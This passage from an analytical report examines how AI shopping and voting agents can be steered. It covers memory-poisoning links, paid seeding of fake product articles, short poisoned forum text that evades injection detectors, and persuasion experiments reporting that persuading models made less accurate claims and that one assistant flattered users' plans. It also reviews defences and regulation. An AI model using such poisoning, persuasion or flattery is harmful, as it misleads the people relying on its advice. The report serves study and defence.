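Here $q_i$ is the product's quality, $p_i$ is its price, and $B_i$ adds bonuses for position, badges and persuasive wording. Sellers choose how aggressively to word their descriptions and how much to bid for prominence. The platform decides how much those bids count in the ranking. Over 20,000 rounds, the sellers and the platform each learn by trial and error what earns them the most.

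Buyers' benefit, measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned and rose by 9.6% when only the sellers did. If these effects added up, buyers would lose 17.4% when both learned, but they lost 37.1%. While the platform ranked by quality, better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions, so persuasive descriptions tended to be for good products. Once the platform sold the top positions, sellers of poor products could buy them, and persuasive wording helped turn those positions into sales. The platform and the sellers did not have to communicate for this to happen, so competition law that depends on finding an agreement might not apply.

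The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumptions. A product in first place gets a bonus of 1.30, while differences in quality and price change the score by only about 0.15. Affonso bases this bonus on the mock shop, where Claude chose from the top row 77% of the time, but the mock shop's estimates imply only about 59% for Gemini. Unlike a real shop, the simulated platform also loses no customers when it sells them bad products. The result is better evidence that the platform has the most power than of the size of the loss, because position bias alone produced a loss of 29.4% and the platform controls position.

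### Links that write to an assistant's memory

If one sentence about a user's tastes can redirect a shopping agent, sellers have a reason to supply it. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were already trying to do this through the "Summarize with AI" buttons that many websites offer. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

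This is memory poisoning, carried out by ordinary businesses. Microsoft's researchers examined 60 days of links in email traffic and found at least 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. Some prompts were meant to store a whole paragraph of advertising copy. The practice probably spread partly because free tools for adding these buttons to a website were easy to find.

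Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction, or whether anyone later received a different recommendation. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

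In response, Microsoft has added protections to Copilot and continues to update them. These protections filter out known injection patterns, separate the user's instructions from outside content, and let users view and delete what the assistant has stored. Separation may help least against these buttons, because clicking one puts the company's words where the user's own request normally goes. Each user has to click, so this route is harder to scale than a web page that thousands of agents retrieve. But Microsoft saw attempts on several assistants, so a user can't avoid the problem just by switching to another.

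### Paid recommendations in China

The clearest public demonstration of paid seeding was made for the annual consumer-rights programme of China's state broadcaster CCTV on 15 March 2026. An industry insider invented a smartwatch called the Apollo-9 and gave it impossible specifications. The insider used publicly sold software to write and spread articles about it, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that after just over ten fake articles, two AI models ranked the watch highly within days.

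Firms sell influence over AI answers as "generative engine optimisation". City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) describes providers who promise, for a fee, to make a client's product appear prominently in AI answers, so that an advertisement looks like an authoritative "standard answer". These providers have a motive to exaggerate, but Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) reports that an investigation found companies had already been feeding promotional articles to AI models in bulk. The consultancy iiMedia, quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, values China's market for generative engine optimisation at 34.9 billion yuan (\$5.1 billion) in 2025, up 67% in a year. That total includes lawful work, so it doesn't measure fraud.

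One staged demonstration can't give a success rate. An invented brand is also an easy case, because there is little other information about it for chatbots to find (a "data void"). Chatbots now identify the Apollo-9 watch as a fake because coverage of the broadcast has filled that void, but the day after the broadcast a video creator fooled the models again with a different product.

### Returns, reviews and advertising law

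A buyer can return a bad smartwatch and also warn others. Bad reviews lower the product's rating, which agents weigh heavily, so a seller who steers agents towards a poor product may soon lose the advantage. Voters have no comparable way to learn from a ballot measure before voting on it again.

This correction works best when the product is plainly bad. A buyer who pays 10% too much for a decent lamp has no reason to complain, because they never saw the better offer. Financial and health advice can take years to prove wrong, and Microsoft found the memory prompts in both industries. Fake reviews would weaken the correction further.

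Some steering may do buyers very little harm. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi and colleagues (2026) had an AI assistant promote randomly chosen "sponsored" e-books. Across two experiments with 2,012 people, this substantially increased sales of those books compared with placing them in ordinary search results, according to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). But when participants could keep the book or take \$1 instead, the two groups' choices didn't differ significantly. This suggests that many of the promoted books were about as good for the buyer as the alternatives, though a \$1 offer is a crude test and weak evidence about expensive purchases.

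Buyers can also check before they pay. In a theoretical model described by CUHK Business School, low-quality firms have to invent online content because they have little genuine content, but consumers typically consult other sources before they decide. A person who lets an agent complete the purchase gives up that check unless the agent does it for them.

Sellers have a lawful motive to optimise their listings, and buyers often benefit. The desk mat's new title was easier to understand and contained nothing false. The law can allow such edits and still punish invented reviews. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* interprets the CCTV broadcast as a sign that Chinese regulators are starting to focus on mass-produced fake endorsements. This line is harder to draw in politics because American law protects a good deal of false political speech, while most countries ban false claims about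 products.

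## How far do people follow what the agent says?

Changing an agent's answers achieves nothing if people go on to decide as they would have anyway. Pass-through is the share of changes in an agent's output that become changes in what people decide. If an attack changes the recommendations that $R$ people receive, and $D$ of them decide differently because of it, then

$$\pi = \frac{D}{R}$$

When an agent votes or buys on its own, its output is the decision, so $\pi = 1$. When a person reads the agent's advice and then chooses, $\pi$ is usually lower.

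The same attack changes more decisions when an agent acts alone than when people choose whether to follow its advice. In the earlier cost example, a \$200,000 attack on a product that handled five million of the ten million decisions changed 2% of those five million, or 100,000, at \$2 each. The attack might have altered 20% of the product's answers, with one person in ten following the altered advice. If the product had acted alone in that case, the attack would have changed a million decisions at 20 cents each.

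### Chatbots told to persuade

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a chatbot to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible left them 8.3 points closer to its side than a control group, compared with 10.6 points for a model told to give facts and evidence. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

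Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on this scale still disagrees with the statement and would probably vote the same way, so a shift of ten points doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring votes. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Participants also said how they would vote if the election were that day. Support for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris model than among those assigned the pro-Trump one, and the corresponding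 gap in support for Trump was 2.2 points. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the gaps were 6 to 10 points. These gaps compare people who heard arguments for opposing sides, so they overstate the effect of one model alone.

Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the American shift in candidate preference lasted more than a month, based on how much of each person's initial change remained. When they compared the two groups directly, about a quarter of the original effect remained, and it was no longer statistically significant. The gap in intended votes for Harris was still 3.0 points, but the gap for Trump had disappeared.

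Newer models are also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited elite competitive debaters, paid them to prepare and let them choose the issues. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it only tied with debaters whom the researchers had coached. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

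### Why a tampered adviser is different

A chatbot told to persuade pursues that goal throughout the conversation and answers every objection. An assistant that has retrieved a planted web page has no such goal. It may repeat one false claim among several true ones, then drop that claim when a follow-up question leads it to better sources. Its answer is more like the 200-word written messages that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in their 2025 UK experiments, although those messages argued for one side throughout. In those experiments, a message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, compared with 10.5 for a conversation with the same model.

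Other differences favour the attacker. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. A chatbot is less persuasive to people who think it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Someone using a tampered assistant has no such warning. People must also engage with a message before they can accept it, as *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) points out. A campaign's chatbot has to attract voters who would rather do something else, whereas an assistant's users have come to it with a question.

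The persuasion experiments therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on pass-through for a tampered adviser.

### Advice that people ask for

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 572 people were asked how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out that AI advice lowered donations by as much as £10.

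The experiment can't show that pass-through is very low, although it looks that way, because the AI and human advisers recommended almost the same thing. When they suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, though, it adapted to what each person already wanted, affirming their plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. The fundraising AI was instructed to win donations, which probably explains why it changed people's behaviour and this one didn't.

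An assistant this agreeable might weaken an attack that pushed against its user's stated views, but it would offer less protection against a false claim that fit them. Maier and colleagues also found that people who thought their adviser agreed with them tended to see it as less manipulative, so a planted claim that suited the user might arouse little suspicion.

*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) tested whether models affect votes when nobody has told them to persuade. In the study, 935 registered US voters exchanged five messages about politics with one of three models. The Democratic candidate's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Everyone talked to a model, so there was no comparison group to show whether the lead would have changed just from answering the same questions twice.

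The closest measurement of how far people follow an agent's advice comes from voting advice applications, websites like Hungary's Voksmonitor that rank parties by how well they match a user's policy views. These sites don't use a chatbot, but people consult them for the same reason. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues studied more than 3,000 British voters around the 2024 general election. They assigned half to use such a site and the other half to answer the same 25 policy questions without seeing a ranking. This let them compare people who saw a party ranked first with people whose answers would have put the same party first but who didn't see the result.

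| When the researchers asked | Increase in support for the top-ranked party |
|---|---|
| Immediately (intended vote) | 3.7 points |
| Three days later (intended vote) | 3.0 points |
| After the election (reported vote) | 1.6 points, not statistically significant |
| After the election, voters who had been undecided | 6.7 points |
| After the election, voters who had already decided | About zero |

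A tampered ranking would probably have moved only a few in every hundred voters who saw it. The effect may be smaller in Britain than elsewhere, because supporters of small parties often vote tactically. When Germann and colleagues counted tactical voters under the party they really preferred, the effect rose from 1.6 to 3.0 points. Most voters are also familiar with the national parties, so they could be much more likely to follow a recommendation about an unknown judge.

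### What good advice can do

Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a test of an AI voter guide on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The guide drew on nonpartisan data from Ballotpedia, while a comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred. The paper reports that the guide's users chose candidates who better matched their own policy preferences. That is a benefit, but it also suggests that the guide affected their choices, and false data in a guide they trusted could have done so too.

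In the BallotBot experiment, Californians used either a chatbot or a traditional digital voter guide. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on how people voted, but the chatbot's users were better at answering in-depth questions about the ballot measures. The chatbot also drew on official voter-guide information, so there was little reason to expect the two groups to vote differently.

### Do people check the advice?

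People seldom open the sources behind an AI answer. In March 2025, Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only about 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Those searches covered every subject, and people may check more carefully before an election. But many users of voting advice applications never look at the parties' policy positions, according to earlier work that Germann and colleagues cite. Habermolt's users rarely corrected their agents.

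Survey responses about distrust of AI don't tell us much about whether people check its answers. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 36% of respondents trusted information from candidates more than information from AI, and 14% trusted AI more. Someone who generally trusts AI less can still accept a specific answer that sounds reasonable.

No one seems to have measured well how often voters notice that a recommendation has changed. Researchers could test this by asking people for their views, giving some of them a recommendation that contradicts those views, and recording how many object before they make a practice choice. They could then repeat the test with advice that fits the person's values but contains a false claim.

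### From users to votes

The share of votes an attack could change is roughly the product of four shares: the voters who use AI for election information, the users who ask for and get a recommendation, the recommendations the attack alters, and the altered recommendations that change a vote (pass-through). The figures below are illustrative.

| Factor | Low case | High case | High divided by low |
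|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who use AI for election information | 8% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Users who get a recommendation | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Recommendations that the attack alters | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| Pass-through | 2% | 50% | 25 |
| **Votes changed per million voters** | **3** | **10,000** | **about 3,100** |

The first row uses Pew's October figure and Hall's estimate that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT for political advice. The second row is a guess. The high figure in the third row is close to the share of ChatGPT's voter guides that cited the Ballot Brief. Using that figure means assuming that almost every such citation would change a recommendation, which favors the attacker. For pass-through, 2% is roughly the British result for all voters, and 50% is a guess about contests in which voters have no opinion of their own.

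Pass-through has the widest range of any factor, so it contributes most to the difference between the two cases. In the high case, 1% of voters switch sides, which changes the margin by two percentage points. If pass-through is instead 6.7%, as it was for undecided British voters, and every other factor stays at its high value, the attack changes 1,340 votes per million and moves the margin by less than 0.3 points.

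Multiplying averages can hide where the risk is greatest. In a city council race, voters often know little about the candidates and few web pages compete with a planted one, so pass-through and the share of altered answers could both be high. With 20,000 voters, the high case changes 200 votes. In better-known races, the factors may partly offset each other. Undecided voters are the easiest to move, but *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that they were less likely than others to say they would look for information.

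### Has AI advice changed an election?

No study has measured the effect of AI advice, tampered with or not, on an actual election result. To measure it, researchers would need to know what each product recommended, to how many voters and where, and how those people would otherwise have voted. AI companies have records of what their products recommended. Estimating how people would otherwise have voted requires a comparison group, which a company could create by randomly varying the sources its assistant uses and then asking consenting users how they voted. Giving some voters worse information would be hard to justify, but a company could compare two accurate sets of sources.

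Surveys of the general public would almost certainly miss an effect of this size. Under the earlier formula for detecting an attack, a survey would need about 2.2 million respondents in each group to detect 1,340 changed votes per million in an evenly divided electorate.

One reading of this gap is that people have overstated the danger. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) cites research showing that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and adds that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. More than half of voters in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden used voting advice applications before recent elections, but the best British evidence suggests that such advice changes few votes. This reading fits the measurements better for presidents, governors and national parties.

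The other reading is that the danger is real but nobody can see it yet. Chatbots answer in private, and outsiders can't inspect the companies' records. An effect too small for a survey to detect could still decide a very close race. Researchers have also mostly studied famous candidates and national issues, so we can learn little from their results about races for judge and school board, where voters have the most reason to ask for help. None of the evidence on how people treat advice applies once an agent casts the vote or makes the purchase itself.

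## What makes an agent harder to steer?

A developer can try to stop manipulation in the training data, in the search results or when the agent reaches its decision. Auditors and regulators can then look for any that got through. The best-tested defences work well against one bad page among many good ones, but much less well in a data void, where bad pages may outnumber good ones.

### Filtering the training data

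The simplest filter is a list of websites that the developer refuses to train on. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where such a list wasn't enough. Tilde, a Latvian company, trained an open model with 30 billion weights on 34 European languages and wanted to keep Russian state propaganda out of it. Its researchers first blocked websites known for spreading propaganda, many of which EU countries ban, but still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. They then used an algorithm to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words they used, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

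The extra step makes sense, since Waight and colleagues found that most copies of Chinese state media in one dataset were on sites that a blocklist would miss. But it deletes documents by subject, whoever wrote them, so it could remove an independent Russian journalist's report on the war along with the propaganda. The clustering also covered only Russian, while the Pravda network translates its articles into many languages. The model's five benchmarks test grammar, reading and general knowledge, so they can't show whether the filtering changed its answers about Ukraine.

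A more basic objection is that whoever filters the data also chooses a viewpoint. A developer in Moscow could use the same procedure to delete Ukrainian sources and describe it in the same words. The usual reply is that unfiltered data isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever publishes most, and governments can afford to publish a lot. I think this justifies some filtering, but not every filter. Blocking outlets that a government controls is easier to defend than deleting whole subjects, and outsiders can dispute either choice only if the developer discloses it, as Tilde did.

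### Labels on sources

Filtering training data does nothing about pages the agent finds later. In May, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show a trust score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. When ChatGPT cited TASS, Russia's state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension showed a score of 15 out of 100. NewsGuard sells the extension for \$4.95 a month, and OpenAI and Google didn't build the labels into their products.

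The score appears after the model has written its answer, so anything it took from TASS stays in the answer. The score helps only subscribers, who are probably already warier than most people. Journalists also need time to rate a site, and the network behind the Kalamazoo Beacon was getting citations within weeks of its launch.

A company can avoid the first problem by applying the ratings before the model answers. NewsGuard's own chatbot does this by drawing only on sources that NewsGuard rates as generally reliable, which are about 12,000 of the 36,000 it has assessed. But this gives one ratings company much more power over what users learn, and the chatbot may have little information about a race that no approved outlet has covered.

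Users may also need to know who owns a site. Novaknown describes two sites that covered Alaska's Senate race, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator. American Independent Media was behind one, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind the other. A local newspaper reported this in August, weeks before NewsGuard's audit, so a chatbot could have looked it up and told the user.

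Neither kind of label helps when an outsider can edit a page on a trusted site. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines agents that run many searches and write a long report. The researchers used 460 questions about risky dietary supplements, adapted from online forums, and estimated that poisoning a single page could make the reports recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. Running many searches gave little protection because the searches often led back to the same few pages that anyone could edit. None of the defences tested stopped the attack without making the reports worse.

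The planted text in that attack was only about 13 words long and contained no instruction. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that tools that look for prompt injections therefore had nothing to find. An agent could ignore forums altogether, but it would then lose many honest first-hand accounts.

### Supplied election data

AI companies can also give their products reliable data directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. ChatGPT and Claude also add a link to a partner's website below many election answers. Schaul and Duncan found that these partnerships did not prevent significant errors. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ each gave wrong answers for more than one in five addresses. For an address in Wyoming, Claude listed two politicians as rivals for the US Senate, but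 one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction.

Companies that described other safeguards had similar problems. Amazon said Alexa draws on established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, but it paused Alexa's voter guides after the Post reported the errors. Google said its systems automatically check AI Mode's claims against trusted data, but AI Mode placed an address in Maryland's 5th district when it was actually in the 4th.

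A product can have the right data and not use it. Matching an address to a district is a simple lookup, and if ordinary software did it and gave the model the result, the model would have few chances to make a mistake. Anthropic had only recently announced its partnership, so the test may understate how much such data can help. Even a perfect system of this kind would mainly help with voting rules and ballots, not with comparing the candidates' policies.

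### Warnings when sources are thin

Jessica Brandt argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that chatbots should tell users when they have found little or poorly sourced information, as many search engines do. In September, Google and Microsoft announced safeguards for the midterms, but their products still repeated the false accusation against James Talarico in October.

Such a warning is hard to build because the product has to recognise copies and common ownership. If it only counted pages, it would treat 37 websites with one owner as broad coverage. Placement matters too. The Post found that chatbots often put their general disclaimers beneath hundreds of words of apparently accurate information, and Jevin West of the University of Washington said that disclaimers have limited effect. A specific warning at the start, such as "the only source for this is an unverified video",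 would probably work better, though I know of no test of this.

### Let each passage vote

When a model reads ten passages together, one malicious passage can determine the whole answer. The agent can instead ask the model the same question ten times, with a different passage each time, and take the majority answer, so that one malicious passage can change only one of the ten answers.

Suppose seven passages support answer A and three support answer B. An attacker who replaces one of the A passages changes the vote to 6–4, and A still wins. Replacing two makes it 5–5. If the leading answer has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, replacing $m$ passages can't change the result as long as

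$$a - b > 2m$$

because each replacement takes at most one vote from the leader and gives one to its rival. This holds whatever the planted passages contain.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed this idea into a defence called RobustRAG, where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, or answering from retrieved documents. Written answers are hard to count as votes because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that enough answers share, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone.

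The researchers tested this version with ten Google results per question. On 100 short-answer questions from the RealtimeQA dataset, with no attack, one model answered 71% correctly with the defence and 69% without it. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker put in one passage. Simulated attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time against the defence, while some had succeeded more than 90% of the time against undefended models. But keywords lose a lot of information in longer answers. When the model wrote short biographies, the defence lowered their quality score from 78 to 65 out of 100, even without an attack.

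*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that loss by selecting whole pages. The model first answers from each page separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't conflict. If two groups are the same size, it keeps the one whose pages ranked higher in the search results. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten pages, when the top page was clean or contained a prompt injection.

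| Defence | Short answers correct, no attack | Short answers correct, attack | Biography score, no attack | Biography score, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 49% | 81 | 66 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 61 | 60 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 80 | 78 |

ReliabilityRAG loses very little accuracy here, though it still has to run the model once per page. Its main proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and that the second model rarely misses a contradiction. Its preference for higher-ranked pages helps only if search rankings reflect reliability, and at least one site in the Kalamazoo Beacon's network briefly ranked above Ballotpedia on Google.

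Running the model ten times for one answer takes a lot of computation. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing passages before the model answers. It forms small combinations of passages and represents each as a point whose position reflects its meaning. It then finds the smallest region that contains more than half of the points and gives the model a blend of the texts at its centre. On one dataset with 20% of the passages poisoned, accuracy was 71% and the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

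The method's guarantee holds only if most combinations of passages contain no poison. Ten passages, for example, form 45 pairs. If two passages are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are poisoned, only 21 are, and the guarantee no longer applies. Even when it applies, the guarantee limits only how far the meaning of the blended text can move and doesn't prove that the final answer is correct.

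Voting also protects the search less than it protects the answer. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains that the usual guarantees apply when a vote picks a single winner, but a search returns several documents. A planted page can therefore get through without ranking first.

### When the majority is wrong

All these methods count passages, and ten passages may come from one source. If a search about bioweapons laboratories in Armenia returns ten copies of the same Telegram post, the post's false claim gets all ten votes. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that even people couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone if the malicious ones outnumbered the useful ones. With five of ten passages corrupted, RobustRAG's guarantee disappears. Giving each group of copies one vote would help, but a publisher can use AI to write ten versions that don't look like copies.

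An agent that searches repeatedly has a further weakness, because what it reads first affects what it searches for next. Luo and colleagues note that the guarantees cover only one round of searching. They describe an experiment in which keeping later searches close to the original question cut the rate of contaminated results from 38.5% to 18.3%. However, the experiment used only ten questions, and legitimate research can also move away from its original question. Agents told to verify what they read do check more, but they rarely correct a claim they have already accepted.

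Many political questions also have no correct answer that a majority vote among retrieved passages could identify. If most of the passages are good, the vote can settle which district an address is in. But if a voter asks which candidate would do more about housing, it shows which opinion appeared most often in the search results, and a campaign can change that by publishing more.

### Testing a recommendation before using it

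In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Andrew Hall suggests that AI companies warn users when small changes to a proposal's wording would reverse the agent's advice. An agent could check for this by rewording a ballot measure ten ways, without changing its legal effect, and making a recommendation on each version. If it recommends a yes vote on the original but on only four of the ten rewordings, the user should know that its advice depends more on the wording than on the policy.

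The agent also has to judge the original several times, because its advice can vary even when the text doesn't. About ten answers to each version are enough to detect a fall in yes recommendations from 90% to 40%, by the formula used earlier for detecting attacks. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 answers to each. The test would therefore catch phrasing that reverses the advice, but miss phrasing that gives one side a slight advantage. A reversal doesn't prove manipulation, since the decision may be close, but a close decision is also worth telling the user about.

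A faithful rewording of a proposal will keep any false claims in it, such as a claim that BlackRock supports it. Hall therefore recommends that agents give little weight to claims about who supports a proposal and concentrate on what it would require. This would probably have stopped both of his successful attacks. However, real endorsements are useful to voters with little time. A reasonable compromise is to ignore endorsements that appear only in the sponsor's text and accept those that the endorser has published itself. Hall did not test these proposals.

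Security engineers have a stronger method for protecting an agent's actions. The agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, and the software then blocks anything outside the plan. This can stop a web page from triggering a purchase. But Luo and colleagues point out that it can't protect the research behind a recommendation, because a research agent has to adjust its plan to what it finds.

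The remaining safeguard for votes and large purchases is to require the owner's approval. Hall says he won't let his own agent vote unsupervised again, and he advises institutions to treat AI as one adviser among several. Approval does little if people accept everything, as most of Habermolt's users did. An agent might get more attention by asking less often, for instance only when its advice changes after a rewording or when it removes an unsupported claim. People also need to be able to see what the agent has stored about them, as Copilot already allows.

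### Audits, logs and incident reports

Outside tests have often got individual problems fixed. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief much less after The Washington Post shared its findings, although other causes may have contributed. Publicity can also alert the people who run the affected sites. After early coverage of the supplement attack, the people running one medical supplement forum recognised that it was a target and changed its moderation.

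But an auditor sees only the answers to its own questions, so it can't tell how many voters saw an error. A company can also fix its answers to the questions in a published audit and still get similar ones wrong. Testing an attack on a commercial product is harder still. The supplement study couldn't fully test OpenAI's and Google's research agents, because that would have meant putting false medical advice on the live web. It could only count citations, and found that 12.1% of Gemini's led to pages written by users. Companies could solve this by letting approved researchers add test pages to a private copy of the search results.

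Citation logs would show which websites a product relied on, for which subjects and how often. A sudden rise in citations to a month-old site could then prompt a check before an election, without anyone having to guess which questions to test. The logs should record topics and totals, not individual conversations, since people's questions reveal their politics and health. After a confirmed case, an incident report could add which page caused the error, how many people received it and how long it took to fix. Logs would miss claims learned in training, because those leave no citation.

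### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, will soon give outsiders some of this access. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

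By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to elections, submit to independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. The Act also requires companies to consider how deliberate manipulation of their service, including by outsiders, contributes to those risks. It doesn't prescribe a defence or set an acceptable error rate, so OpenAI could comply and its service could still repeat a planted claim. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act's data-access rules in a related case, to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

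It is unsettled whether the Act covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as one of the search engine's "related systems". The question matters because data poisoning can affect an answer even when ChatGPT doesn't search.

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence an election or how people vote. Providers of such systems must guard against outsiders who poison the training data or craft inputs to cause errors. A 2026 amendment delayed these duties until 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

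The word "intends" probably excludes general assistants, even if millions of people ask them how to vote. A company that turned one into a dedicated voting adviser might be covered, because anyone who repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The category covers only elections and referendums, so it leaves out agents that shop or vote on shareholder proposals.

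The EU's political advertising rules, which have applied in full since October 2025, mainly regulate the people who pay for, sell and publish advertisements. Publishers must label political advertisements and name their sponsors. A European website that ran a paid article for a campaign would normally have to label it, even if the campaign had placed it there for chatbots to find. The rules don't clearly require an assistant to repeat the label when it summarises the article, and they don't require the assistant's provider to look for unlabelled advertisements.

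In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and since 2024 it has had a rule against fake reviews. These powers mainly apply to sellers who invent reviews, but they could also apply to a provider that misled users about how it chose its recommendations or exposed them to serious harm they couldn't reasonably avoid. No general federal rule requires a provider to test its assistant for manipulation by outsiders. The FTC's powers concern commerce, so they would rarely apply to a false web page about a candidate.

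## Would requiring a variety of agents help?

Requiring a variety of agents would limit how many people one successful attack can reach, but only if the agents differ in whatever the attack exploits. Filters, source labels and passage voting instead make each agent harder to mislead.

### What could vary?

| What differs between products | Attack this could contain | What the products may still share |
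|---|---|---|
| Owner | An insider edits an assistant's instructions | The model, if several companies license the same one |
| Underlying model | A prompt injection or phrase that works on one model | Training data and search results |
| Training data | Planted text or state propaganda | The public web, which most datasets draw on |
| Search index | A planted page that ranks well in one index | Pages that every index includes |
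| Political outlook | A slant in one agent's advice | Everything else, if one company sells every outlook |
| Operator's instructions | A proposal worded to suit one set of principles | The model and its sources |

Suppose twelve brands have equal shares of a market. Three models each power four brands, while one search index serves eight brands and another serves four. Assume that brands with a shared component always fail together when someone attacks it, and that other failures are independent. The market then has 12 effective targets for an attack on one brand's instructions, 3 for an attack on a model, and only 1.8 for a planted page that fools one index. If a thirteenth brand launches on the index that serves eight, the last figure falls to 1.7, making the market slightly easier to attack.

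### One strong product or ten weaker ones?

In the model of joint failure, all of a product's decisions go wrong when it fails. If a single well-defended product handles a million decisions and fails 1% of the time, an average of 10,000 decisions go wrong. If ten products split those decisions equally and each fails 5% of the time, the average is 50,000.

The chance of a very large failure changes in the opposite direction. For more than half of the decisions to go wrong, at least six of the ten products must fail at once. If they fail independently, the probability is

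$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{10-k} \approx 0.0000028$$

or about 2.8 in a million, compared with 1% for the single product. The last column of the table uses $r = 0.4$, roughly the correlation that Begin and colleagues measured between different models. It assumes that 40% of the time a common cause makes all ten products fail or all ten hold.

| Decisions that go wrong together | One product | Ten products, $r = 0$ | Ten products, $r = 0.4$ |
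|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 1% | 40% | 26% |
| At least 20% | 1% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| At least 30% | 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| At least 40% | 1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| More than 50% | 1% | 0.0003% | 2.0% |

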